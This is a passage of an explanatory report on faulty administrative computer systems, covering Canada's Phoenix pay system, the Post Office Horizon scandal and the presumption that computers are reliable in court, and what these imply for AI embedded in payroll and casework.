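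One safeguard is a parallel run, in which officials calculate everyone's pay in both systems and compare the results. The department says it will do this for more than 400,000 employees. It should be a good way to find faults in Dayforce, provided that officials agree on what counts as a difference, which isn't certain. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation* records that a project team that moved the Phoenix database recommended using one standard calculation for differences.

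A parallel run is much worse at catching errors that both systems share. If the clerk's acting appointment is still in the backlog, Phoenix and Dayforce will both pay her C$2,500, and the comparison will show no difference. Only a document from outside both systems, such as her appointment letter, would reveal the missing C$300.

### What AI could change

Any lesson from Phoenix about AI is an inference. AI seems most likely to help with the backlog, and the department is already developing an AI assistant for its pay advisers. If software could reliably prepare simple cases, advisers would have more time for the six-year-old ones, and faster processing would prevent some overpayments. AI might also catch data-entry errors by comparing appointment letters with personnel records before each pay run. Some improvements need no AI, such as the automatic emails that now remind managers to approve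 overtime and unpaid leave.

AI could make the problem worse where one system feeds another. Suppose an AI agent misreads the start date in the clerk's appointment letter, enters it, recalculates her pay, starts recovering a supposed overpayment and closes the case. When people do this work, the case may wait for weeks between steps, but each person who handles it has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent could finish within minutes, before anyone notices the mistake. It could correct the error just as quickly once someone found it, but people rarely have a reason to reopen a closed case.

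Moving to a new system carries a similar risk. AI could help officials find conflicting dates in 30 personnel systems, but it could also fill in missing dates with plausible guesses. A missing date will often raise an exception, but a wrong date in the right format would probably pass straight into Dayforce.

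## How an organisation denies that its system is wrong

Canada's government admits that Phoenix pays people wrongly and publishes the size of its backlog. By contrast, the British Post Office spent most of two decades telling the people who ran its branches that its accounting system, Horizon, had the right figures and that they owed the money that appeared to be missing.

Denial here means continuing to treat a system's output as correct despite evidence that calls for a proper investigation. The definition depends on what an organisation does, not on what its staff believe, so it covers both a manager who lies about a known fault and one who never checks because they sincerely think every complaint is an excuse. It doesn't cover an organisation that investigates a complaint properly and then rejects it.

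A branch manager who pays money she doesn't owe loses the same amount whether or not the organisation believes its own denial. Belief does affect blame, and sometimes liability, as in the Robodebt misfeasance claim. But it can take years to establish what people believed, and the harm continues in the meantime.

Staff at the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, treated complaints about the Horizon system as isolated and blamed users. The companies withheld error records, and the Post Office defended Horizon in court and penalised people who doubted it.

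### Horizon and the subpostmasters' contracts

Horizon grew out of a joint project between the Post Office and the welfare department to pay benefits by card. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling on the system's reliability, describes how the Post Office and its supplier, ICL Pathway, reused the work after that project collapsed in 1999. ICL Pathway later became part of Fujitsu. By early 2002 every branch used Horizon, according to the first volume of the report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams.

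Subpostmasters run branches under contract to the Post Office. Horizon recorded their transactions, and every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's figures. For example, a branch might start with £10,000 in cash, take in £50,000 and pay out £45,000, so it should hold £15,000. If the subpostmaster counted only £14,000, she had a shortfall of £1,000. The cause might be theft, a miscount or a typing mistake, but Horizon might also have recorded the £50,000 or the £45,000 wrongly.

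The Post Office held subpostmasters liable under their contracts for these apparent losses. They had to deal with any shortfall before they could open for the next trading period, and they made up amounts below £150 from their own money. From 2005, they could "settle centrally" for larger amounts, which in practice meant asking for time to pay.

Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect at Fujitsu told the court that this was deliberate. A subpostmaster could phone a helpline, but the system did not record the dispute, and she still had to complete her accounts using Horizon's figures. The Post Office later argued that these completed accounts were legally settled between the two sides. The court rejected this argument because subpostmasters had no way to refuse the figures, so they could not be said to have agreed to them.

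This process let the Post Office remove a difference without explaining it, although it looked like reconciliation. Subpostmasters also struggled to investigate differences themselves, because they could see their transactions for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for a busy day would be.

### Three bugs

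About 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to court. In the trial about the software, two experts listed 29 possible bugs, and Mr Justice Fraser found evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect on branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert accepted at least 12.

One of the 22 bugs is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. The first version of Horizon copied transactions between the computers in a branch, but a fault in the underlying software sometimes stopped the copying. In September 2005, staff at Callendar Square moved cash from one stock unit (roughly, one counter position) to another. The receiving unit didn't show the transfer, so staff entered it again, and the original entry then reappeared. For a £1,000 transfer, Horizon would record £2,000 arriving, and the branch would seem to be £1,000 short.

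The branch's accounts came out £6,414.46 short, mostly because of doubled transfers and customer deposits that staff had entered twice. A warning appeared while they were completing the accounts, but the helpline told them to continue. Horizon's support desk agreed there had been a "navigation problem", said it had fixed the problem, and closed the call. The Post Office team that could have put the disputed money on hold refused to do so for the transfers. The subpostmaster's area manager supported him, but the helpdesks kept referring the manager to one another without giving an answer.

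In January 2006 the subpostmaster reported a new loss of about £43,000, which had appeared and then corrected itself. The support desk told him that there was no system problem. A month later, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the underlying fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu released a fix that March, but Fraser concluded that the fault's effects lasted until 2010.

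The Dalmellington bug affected the next version, Horizon Online, which the Post Office introduced in 2010. In 2015 a subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to an outreach branch, a part-time service in a place such as a village hall. An earlier log-on process had not closed properly. The program that recorded cash deliveries checked for unfinished processes, found this one, and wrongly treated its own work as incomplete. The screen therefore stayed open, and the program recorded the delivery again each time she pressed Enter. After three extra presses, Horizon showed £32,000 arriving, and the outreach branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

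The Post Office corrected her accounts within weeks. Fujitsu then found 112 incidents at 88 branches over the previous five years. On the evidence before the court, no subpostmaster had ended up paying for them, because someone had corrected or reversed the false entries. But Fraser accepted that neither company had recognised the bug before late 2015. The bug was easy to miss because its effects looked exactly like those of a user entering the same delivery several times.

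A third bug, the receipts and payments mismatch, hid shortfalls from subpostmasters. Suppose a branch was £100 short in 2010. When the subpostmaster closed the trading period, Horizon displayed an option to move the £100 to a holding account. If she pressed Cancel, Horizon reset the shortfall to zero in the branch's accounts. If she then closed the period in the same session, her accounts balanced, but the Post Office's central accounts still showed £100 missing. The bug affected about 60 branches.

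In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss what to do about a bug in Horizon. They could change the branches' records remotely, collect or refund the money through the central accounts, or write off about £20,000. The meeting notes list several risks if the bug became widely known, including a loss of confidence in Horizon, an effect on "ongoing legal cases", and "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The group recommended collecting or refunding the money, and the Post Office did not publicise the bug.

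Horizon's architect suggested a more respectable reason for the secrecy, a fear that dishonest subpostmasters would exploit the bug. That might have justified a few weeks' silence while Fujitsu prepared a fix, which it planned to finish in October 2010. It doesn't explain why, as far as Fraser knew, the Post Office didn't acknowledge the bug until a solicitors' letter of July 2016.

### Isolated complaints and careless users

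The Post Office could correct one person's accounts without fixing the fault that caused the error. In 2011 a bug brought old figures back into the accounts of about 15 branches, one of which lost £9,799.88. The two branches with the largest errors complained, and the Post Office wrote off their losses or gains without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The same figures came back a year later. This time Fujitsu received a branch's complaint on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the cause by 28 February.

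Treating complaints separately also weakened each of them. In May 2000 one branch's discrepancy of £6,343.07 inexplicably doubled to £12,686.14. The subpostmasters' lawyers showed the court similar doublings over the next 18 years, including three in a single week of 2018. The Post Office's barrister objected that these were "individual instances of individual problems". The doublings did have different technical causes, and an engineer would need to repair each one separately. But a subpostmaster trying to show that she hadn't caused a doubled figure only needed to know that Horizon could produce one, and each additional cause made it more plausible that Horizon was at fault.

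Fujitsu's support staff often blamed the user, even when their own evidence suggested otherwise. In the early 2000s, several subpostmasters reported "phantom" sales, which appeared on the screen when nobody had touched it. Visiting engineers saw this happen at one branch, and a Fujitsu employee recorded activity overnight while a branch was closed. Fujitsu still attributed the problem to users and closed the case as "No Fault in Product". At another branch, engineers replaced the touch screen, saw no improvement, and assumed the user was responsible.

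These labels then distorted a count of software errors that a Fujitsu manager prepared for the court. The manager left out cases labelled "Administrative Response", including a 1999 discrepancy of over £1 million that Fujitsu's own record attributed to "a known software error". Fraser rejected the count as wholly unreliable.

Some people at the Post Office may have sincerely believed that users were nearly always at fault. Angela van den Bogerd, one of its senior witnesses, suggested that they were in "99 out of 100" cases. Fraser did not know where she got the figure, but even if it was correct, it would not justify assuming user error in every case. If branches had 10,000 shortfalls a year, that assumption would create 100 false debts a year.

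An average is also weak evidence about someone with a long record of accurate accounts. *Post Office Group Litigation*, the court's earlier 2019 judgment on the contracts, describes a Mrs Stubbs, who had a series of unexplained shortfalls after more than two decades with a good record. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for her shortfalls than for a new subpostmaster's.

### The error log and remote access

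Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, a searchable collection of faults and ways to deal with them. When the subpostmasters' lawyers asked for it, the Post Office's solicitors replied that the documents were irrelevant, "if they exist". By October 2016 the solicitors accepted that the log existed but still called it irrelevant. In 2017 the Post Office argued that the log dealt with minor matters and that it had no control over the log because it belonged to Fujitsu. The Post Office's barrister told the court that the log covered things like a printer that needed a kick.

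He also suggested a compromise, letting the two experts inspect the log. Both found it highly relevant, and the Post Office's own expert called it "a rich source of evidence". It led them to a separate set of incident records, of which the Post Office eventually disclosed more than 218,000. The Post Office had been entitled to the log all along under its contract with Fujitsu. In October 2019, after the trial had ended, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more entries, which Fujitsu had previously said no longer existed.

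Fraser thought the Post Office had relied on false information from Fujitsu. That makes it less likely that the Post Office deliberately concealed the facts on this point, but it could have read its own contract and asked to see the log. A customer that repeats its supplier's assurances without checking them is still in denial under the definition used here.

The two companies also gave a misleading account of remote access. A shortfall is weaker evidence against a subpostmaster if somebody else can change her accounts. Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an entry they inserted could look like hers. They needed some access to support the system, but too many of them had extremely broad powers, and the audit trail was poor. There were no logs of the most powerful users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs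 recorded only when those users logged on and off.

The subpostmasters' expert found that staff had used one of these powerful roles 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Fujitsu said that the vast majority of these uses were for support work that didn't involve changing accounts, but its logs were too poor to show how many did.

Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the court about remote access. Stephen Parker, who managed Fujitsu's support centre, initially called Roll's account "inaccurate and misleading" but later corrected his evidence. Fraser found that when Parker signed his first statement, he knew that transactions could be inserted and chose to give the opposite impression. This is the judgment's clearest example of knowing denial by an individual, and it concerns the supplier rather than the Post Office.

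### Prosecutions and the price of doubting Horizon

From 2000 until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to bring its own criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, the public prosecuting authorities brought the cases. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, prosecutors used Horizon to prove that money was missing and then argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. They told the courts, directly or by implication, that the data was wholly reliable. The common-law presumption of reliability helped them, because under it courts assume that a computer has worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not.

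The courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. The Post Office also wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that never occurred. Some went bankrupt or were imprisoned, and the inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides (Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025).

The Post Office's account of the Callendar Square bug shows how treating faults as isolated helped it in court. A 2007 High Court judgment in a claim against a subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, mentioned the bug as a problem at one branch. In January 2019 the Post Office's solicitors still wrote that it was known to have affected only that branch. In a 2015 spreadsheet, a Fujitsu engineer had listed 30 branches, which she described as only "the majority" of the cases that had reached her team. The subpostmasters' lawyers received the spreadsheet seven working days before the trial.

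The Post Office suspended subpostmasters or ended their contracts over disputed shortfalls, so people who doubted Horizon could lose their branches. It also made counterclaims against people in the group action, including for fraud. During the trial it applied to have the judge, Fraser, removed, which interrupted the hearings for weeks. He refused, and the Court of Appeal did not allow an appeal. He later compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to maintaining "that the earth is flat".

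There is less evidence about doubters inside the Post Office. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on an online article about the Dalmellington bug. A senior manager ordered an urgent review and cancelled it later the same day. The surviving emails are heavily redacted, and no witness explained the cancellation. The episode shows that even the chief executive's question could go unanswered, but not that the Post Office punished anybody for asking.

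In the same month, the board approved a strategy that described the Post Office's technology as "not fit for purpose", while the solicitors were telling the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls. These positions don't necessarily conflict, since the strategy's criticisms included cost and difficulty of change, and a system can be expensive and outdated without producing false figures. But the board's loss of confidence in the technology gave it good reason to ask whether the accounts were reliable.

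### Who knew, and what has happened since

Fraser left the question of who knew what to later trials. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" this about the first version. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

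The phrase "should have known" leaves open how many people lied and how many failed to ask. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses, but Williams is leaving the detailed evidence about what people knew for a later volume. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still announced only the first volume.

Railton, the Post Office's chair, writes in *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". In a statement released by the Post Office, he adds that many people "made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. He names nobody, but this probably describes fairly how the denial lasted so long. A support engineer, a helpline adviser, a lawyer and a board member could each rely on another's assurance without any of them planning a cover-up.

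The inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for redress in mid-2025 and expected hundreds more. The Post Office itself was still making offers in the scheme for people it had wrongly held liable for shortfalls. Williams recommended that it never offer less than the independent panel advised, and that the government pay for claimants' legal advice before they chose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. He also proposed redress for badly affected close relatives, and a permanent public body to run future schemes for people wronged by public organisations.

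By October 2026, redress payments had reportedly passed £1.7 billion, and police reportedly had 15 suspects. Fujitsu has promised to contribute to the cost. Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, is also under review.

### Why denial paid, and whether it would with AI

Denying the errors eventually cost the Post Office and taxpayers far more than admitting them early would have. But the people deciding individual complaints had several reasons to reject them. It is an inference that people in an organisation deploying embedded AI would have the same reasons.

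The most direct reason for denial was money. If the Post Office accepted that a £500 shortfall was false, it gave up a claim to £500 and might have to pay Fujitsu for the detailed audit data. If it rejected the complaint, the subpostmaster paid. Fujitsu also had an incentive, because its contract included financial penalties for some software faults but not for those it classed as low priority.

With embedded AI, this incentive would depend on who loses from the error. If an AI agent pays a supplier's invoice twice, the deployer loses money and will want to find the fault. If the agent wrongly cuts a claimant's benefit, the deployer saves money until the claimant successfully challenges the decision. A deployer could therefore become very good at finding errors that cost it money while missing those that cost other people money.

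Organisations that use learned models might have less reputational reason to deny errors than the Post Office had with Horizon. The Post Office had insisted that Horizon was reliable, so admitting to one bug threatened its whole position, and it described the group action as "an existential threat" to its business. An organisation can admit from the start that a learned model makes mistakes, which should make any single mistake less embarrassing to accept.

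The same admission could make it easier to dismiss a pattern of errors. Suppose the porter's hospital accepts that its model gets 300 of 10,000 overtime notes wrong, or 3 per cent. Night staff wrote only 500 of those notes, but the model got 150 of them wrong, or 30 per cent. If the hospital tells each nurse who complains that a few errors are normal, it will be right about the average but miss a serious fault. To find the fault, it would have to calculate error rates for separate groups.

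Past decisions also make a fault harder to admit. Every conviction based on Horizon gave the Post Office another reason to defend the system, because accepting that the data could be wrong would cast doubt on old cases as well as current ones. AI in payroll or casework will rarely lead to prosecutions on that scale, but it could influence thousands of dismissals, benefit decisions or debt demands, and admitting a fault in the model could mean rechecking them all.

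After replacing a model, a deployer may be tempted to answer complaints about the old version by saying that the new one works well. The Post Office's expert concentrated on the version of Horizon in use when he wrote his report, which both experts considered relatively robust. Fraser refused to treat this as evidence about earlier versions, and Williams has since said that confidence in the current one may not be fully justified either. An AI vendor might replace its model several times a year, so to examine an old decision, a deployer would need to know which version made it and still be able to run that version.

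Finally, the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to find out whether Horizon had caused a shortfall. According to an internal document, Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow" and the Post Office did "not hold the power" in negotiations. Fujitsu also kept problems from its customer. In a record about support staff who had excessive access to branch data, Fujitsu noted that the customer was "not aware of this problem or change".

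A deployer of embedded AI could depend on its software vendor even more than the Post Office depended on Fujitsu, particularly if the vendor gets the model from another company and can't fully explain the output either. The Post Office had a contractual right to see Fujitsu's error log, even if it didn't use it. A deployer without such a right could sincerely repeat its vendor's assurances for years with no way to check them.

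## Who has to prove that the computer was wrong

A rule of evidence made the Post Office's denials harder to challenge in court. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was working properly, because the law presumed it was. When the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmaster Seema Misra for theft, she argued that a computer problem had caused the shortfalls at her branch. She couldn't show what the problem was, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

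The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court on a disputed point. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution has to make the jury sure that the defendant is guilty. In a civil claim, the claimant has to show that its case is more likely true than not. A presumption is something the court accepts without proof, and a rebuttable presumption holds only until there is enough evidence against it.

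The presumption of reliability is rebuttable. If a defendant produces evidence that the computer may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove to the criminal standard that it was reliable, according to Mason, a barrister who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence. So in theory Misra only had to produce some evidence that Horizon might have been wrong, not prove that it was. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

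### From section 69 to the presumption

The law used to put the work on the other side. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A court could not admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless someone showed two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
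- The computer was operating properly at the relevant times, or any fault was not one that could have affected the document or its accuracy.

The Post Office would have had to meet both conditions before the court could consider a computer printout as evidence of a £1,000 shortfall.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". It recommended that courts instead presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and it counted computers as mechanical instruments. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Post Office began using Horizon data to prosecute people.

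The Post Office had asked for the repeal. According to the Law Gazette, it told the Commission that prosecutions of subpostmasters might fail merely because computer records did not satisfy the section's "technical requirements". The Crown Prosecution Service also wanted the section repealed. The Post Office's request doesn't show that it already expected Horizon to be faulty, because any prosecutor would prefer fewer formalities.

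James Christie later compared the Commission's work with the sources it cited. He concluded, in a passage Mason quotes, that the Commission had "misunderstood, or misrepresented" the main sources it presented as favouring repeal. The experts it cited had all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

Section 69 may have protected people less well than its wording suggests. In February 2026, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about a Northumberland postmistress who had just received the letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, while the section was still in force. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), a collection of debate transcripts. One case doesn't show how courts usually applied section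 69, but restoring it would probably achieve little unless judges insisted on real evidence.

### The case for the presumption

Supporters of the presumption can argue that most computers work properly, that their faults are usually obvious, that an opponent who doubts a particular computer can point to a fault, and that courts would become clogged if every party had to prove that its computers worked.

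A court needs to know how likely the disputed answer is to be wrong, even though most computers give the right answer most of the time. Suppose an accounting system produces 120,000 branch accounts a year, of which 99.9 per cent are right and the other 120 show false shortfalls. If theft causes another 240 real shortfalls, then, ignoring honest mistakes, a third of all the shortfalls are false (120 out of 360). Prosecutors only deal with the branches that have shortfalls, so the 99.9 per cent figure would badly mislead a jury.

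Writing for the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, Mason complains that the Commission produced no evidence that computers are reliable. He says a 2020 critique by Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas demonstrates that they are not. He also objects that the presumption does not distinguish hardware from software, which causes the great majority of failures. That distinction weakens the comparison with mechanical instruments. A worn part usually affects one machine and often makes its readings steadily worse, whereas a software defect is present in every copy from the day it is installed and may do nothing until an unusual sequence of events triggers it. Horizon's Dalmellington bug, for example, was triggered by an unfinished log-on.

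Paul Marshall, another barrister, calls the Commission's advice a "colossal" error. He argues that it rested on the false beliefs that operators can usually see computer errors and that they cause most of them. The courts' own computers are a counterexample. Solicitors Journal refers to revelations in August 2025 that the court service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost. The presumption does most damage when the defendant saw nothing unusual, and matters least when the fault was obvious and she can describe what happened.

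The Commission foresaw that defendants might struggle to find evidence of a fault. It wrote that it "could therefore take very little" to rebut the presumption if a defendant could not be expected to produce more. It also expected courts not to convict someone "merely because the defence had failed to adduce evidence of malfunction" that the defence had no way to obtain. If courts had followed this advice, a subpostmaster's long record of good accounts followed by a sudden unexplained shortfall might have been enough to make the Post Office prove that Horizon was reliable.

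In practice, some courts were much less receptive. Lord Beamish said that June Tooby, a County Durham postmistress who used Horizon's predecessor, Capture, told the judge why she thought the program was wrong, and that he dismissed her argument out of hand. Mason says judges often refuse to order the disclosure that defendants need to challenge computer evidence. These accounts come from a campaigner and a critic, and nobody knows how many other prosecutions the presumption affected.

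The Ministry of Justice has blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, according to New Law Journal. This explanation is partly persuasive, especially since the Post Office later resisted handing over Fujitsu's error log. But the presumption that the computer was working correctly also gave the Post Office less reason to look for faults. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must check it for faults, and may find some that have to be disclosed.

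Ministers have defended the presumption mainly by arguing that changing it could cause delays, because computer evidence is so common. In 2024 Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, and later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour minister, made this argument in the Lords. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, replied in the February 2026 debate that the law can't leave computer evidence unchallenged if it is so pervasive.

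In the same debate, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, warned that restoring section 69 in its original form could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the police computer (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She is probably right about a rule that applies to every document, but her argument is much weaker against a rule that applies only to disputed evidence. Levitt herself saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

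Other countries also have stricter rules for computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, read out examples from a letter Levitt had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. That is some evidence against the ministers' fears, but summaries this short don't show how strictly the courts apply the rules.

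### Disclosing the known bugs first

In August 2020 Alex Chalk, then a justice minister, asked Marshall how courts could handle computer evidence better. Marshall and eight co-authors, including Christie, Ladkin, Littlewood, Mason and Thimbleby, proposed that the party relying on the evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs and how that party had managed it. This disclosure would be automatic and meant to show that the system was professionally managed, according to Computer Weekly's *Government to change unfair private prosecutions used to prosecute innocent subpostmasters*.

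Under this rule, the Post Office would have had to obtain Fujitsu's error log and give it to Misra before she had to explain what might have gone wrong. She could then have looked for bugs with effects like the ones at her branch. This division of work seems sensible because each side would contribute what it was best placed to know.

Companies cannot disclose bugs that nobody has recognised, and the Dalmellington bug went unrecognised for about five years. Evidence about how the companies managed the system could help. If a court learned, for example, that support staff closed unexplained cases as user error, it would have good reason to doubt that the list of known bugs was complete.

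Alistair Kelman, who wrote a book on computer evidence for lawyers, proposes a standard statement in seven parts. An organisation would write six of them in advance, keep them up to date as internal audit reports, and draft only the seventh for each case. Solicitors Journal suggests that this would cost the public nothing, which is too optimistic because government departments would have to write the statements too. The proposal would still move much of the work out of the courtroom. Thimbleby would instead reverse the presumption. He expects insurers to help bridge the gap between the reliability that courts want and what manufacturers provide.

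Chalk referred the Marshall paper to the chair of the committee responsible for the Criminal Procedure Rules. But in May 2022 another justice minister, James Cartlidge, said the government had "no plans to review the presumption".

### Reform since January 2025

The government changed its position on 21 January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on software in criminal cases. The ministry asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. The call closed on 15 April 2025.

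The ministry proposed to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records. The reform would cover accounting systems such as Horizon, automated fraud detection and AI, but not text messages, emails, photographs or breathalyser readouts. The boundary is not always clear. Breathalyser readouts are excluded even though the device uses software to turn a sensor reading into a number. The exclusion for emails covers communications "between people", so it might not cover an AI agent's email reporting that a supplier has agreed to a refund.

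Campaigners then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed Amendment 61, which would have restored section 69. She withdrew it after Levitt's warning about the courts and proposed a narrower version, Amendment 21, in March. This would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Text messages that both sides accepted would therefore have needed no extra proof.

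After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot understood that she planned to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules rather than a new statute. Chakrabarti also withdrew the second amendment, but warned that the details of the rules would matter. Kidron asked how someone without access to a system could challenge its output under the new process, and called the plan a "quick fix" that didn't fully address the presumption (Parallel Parliament).

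The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. In September 2026, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry of Justice was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

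### When the vendor has replaced the model

Suppose the hospital's payroll vendor adds a machine-learning model that rates timesheets for likely fraud. In March the model scores the porter's timesheet 0.9, and she is later prosecuted. By her trial in November, the vendor has replaced the model twice and no longer has the March version. We have to infer from the existing rule how a court would treat the score.

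Section 69 and the presumption both concern whether a computer was operating properly, which is an awkward test for a learned model. If a model normally gives 3 per cent of honest timesheets a high score, it is operating as expected when it gives the porter's honest timesheet a high score. The court could accept that the model was working and still not know whether she had lied about her hours.

It would be more useful to know how often the March version was wrong, particularly about timesheets like hers. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that developers and prosecutors should have to prove a system's reliability. It also argued that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of probabilistic tools as important evidence for the defence.

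The porter's lawyer might ask the hospital to score the timesheet again. If the November model gave it 0.4, a court that followed the Commission's advice might find this enough to rebut the presumption. But the hospital could reply that the models were trained on different data and that the old one may have been right. Without the March version, the argument would be very hard to settle.

If the court kept the presumption, the porter would suffer from the loss of evidence she never controlled. If the prosecution had to prove reliability, it could not rely on the score without evidence about the old model, and the hospital would have a reason to make its vendor keep old versions. Requiring the prosecution to prove reliability fits the Commission's reasoning better, because the porter can't be expected to produce evidence from a model that no longer exists. The prosecution might not need the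 score. If the ward roster and door records show that she was absent, they are better evidence than the score, which only explains why somebody checked.

The people with the most reason to look for a fault often have the least access to evidence of one. The porter has her diary and perhaps a colleague who saw her at work. The hospital can check whether the model wrongly flagged other staff, and an integrator may know how the alert was configured. Only the vendor, or the company that supplied its model, is likely to have the test results and the old versions. A duty that covered only what the hospital already held would therefore miss much of the important evidence.

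### Debts and disciplinary hearings

Many people accused on the basis of a computer record never face a criminal court. The Post Office wrongly held far more subpostmasters liable for losses than the courts convicted. The hospital might likewise try to recover a supposed overpayment from the porter's wages, or discipline her at an internal hearing, where its own managers decide what counts as proof.

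Most of the recent reform effort would not apply to these cases, because the call for evidence covered only criminal proceedings. Arbuthnot asked whether the government would also change the Civil Procedure Rules. An earlier amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, was meant to overturn the presumption in both civil and criminal law.

| Proposal | Criminal trial | Civil claim for a debt | Internal hearing or deduction from pay |
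|---|---|---|---|
| Restore section 69 | Yes | No | No |
| Change the Criminal Procedure Rules | Yes | No | No |
| Amendment 21 | Yes | Unclear, as it referred only to "proceedings" | No |
| Data bill amendment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure under the Marshall proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kelman's seven statements | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |

Kelman's proposal could help indirectly because the organisation would have to keep most of its statement up to date even when it had no case in court. The porter or her union could ask to see it before a hearing, although she would need a legal or contractual right to insist. Civil reform could also affect disputes that never reach a judge. A worker has a strong reason to pay if she expects the court to believe the computer, but an employer that would have to prove that its system was reliable might check the debt before demanding it.

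None of these proposals deals well with a rule error. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove their debts, yet the department could have shown that its computer was working properly. People in that position need the organisation to prove the debt itself, with evidence of their actual earnings as well as evidence that the computer worked.

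## Where vendors have put AI in payroll, finance and case management

How much an organisation should have to prove about an AI system depends on what the system did. The hospital has little to defend if the AI only flagged the porter's timesheet for a payroll clerk to check, but a good deal more if it cut her pay.

At the March 2026 staff briefing on Canada's pay systems, somebody asked how much AI the government would use in them. Kim Steele, the official in charge of the technology, replied that most large enterprise systems now "come with AI built right into the system", according to the transcript from Public Services and Procurement Canada. She said the AI in Dayforce helped people find information, but people made the decisions. In the demonstration staff had just watched, a manager typed "period review" into a search bar and got her team's hours, overtime and costs.

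Searching is about the mildest thing that embedded AI can do. Other functions come much closer to changing what somebody is paid.

### Flagging, drafting and acting

Suppose the hospital's payroll vendor adds AI that compares each timesheet with earlier ones. It flags the porter's two overtime hours as unusual, and a clerk checks them. Flagging changes only which cases someone checks, and the porter probably never learns that the AI flagged hers.

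Drafting goes further. The AI reads the porter's note, "stayed on for handover", and recommends paying the two hours as overtime. The clerk can accept, edit or reject the recommendation. In finance, the AI might suggest which invoice a payment belongs to. In social work, it might turn a recording of a home visit into a case note for the social worker to correct. Once she saves the note, it becomes part of the system of record, and a colleague who reads it a year later may not know which sentences she wrote.

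An AI agent can also enter overtime, pay an invoice or close a case itself, so it needs permission to change records.

| | What the AI reads | What it can change | Who sees its output first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Records such as timesheets and invoices | The list of cases to check | A clerk or auditor |
| Drafting or recommending | Records, plus rules, notes or recordings | Nothing until a person accepts the draft | The person handling the case |
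| Acting | The same material, plus the results of its own earlier steps | Pay entries, ledger postings or the status of a case | Possibly nobody until after the change |

The approval step matters more than the name of the function. An agent that must wait for a clerk's approval is only making a recommendation, but a "recommendation" that takes effect after 24 hours unless somebody objects is an action. A customer can tell which one it has by asking what happens if nobody responds, since under Robodebt, people who didn't answer a letter were issued a debt.

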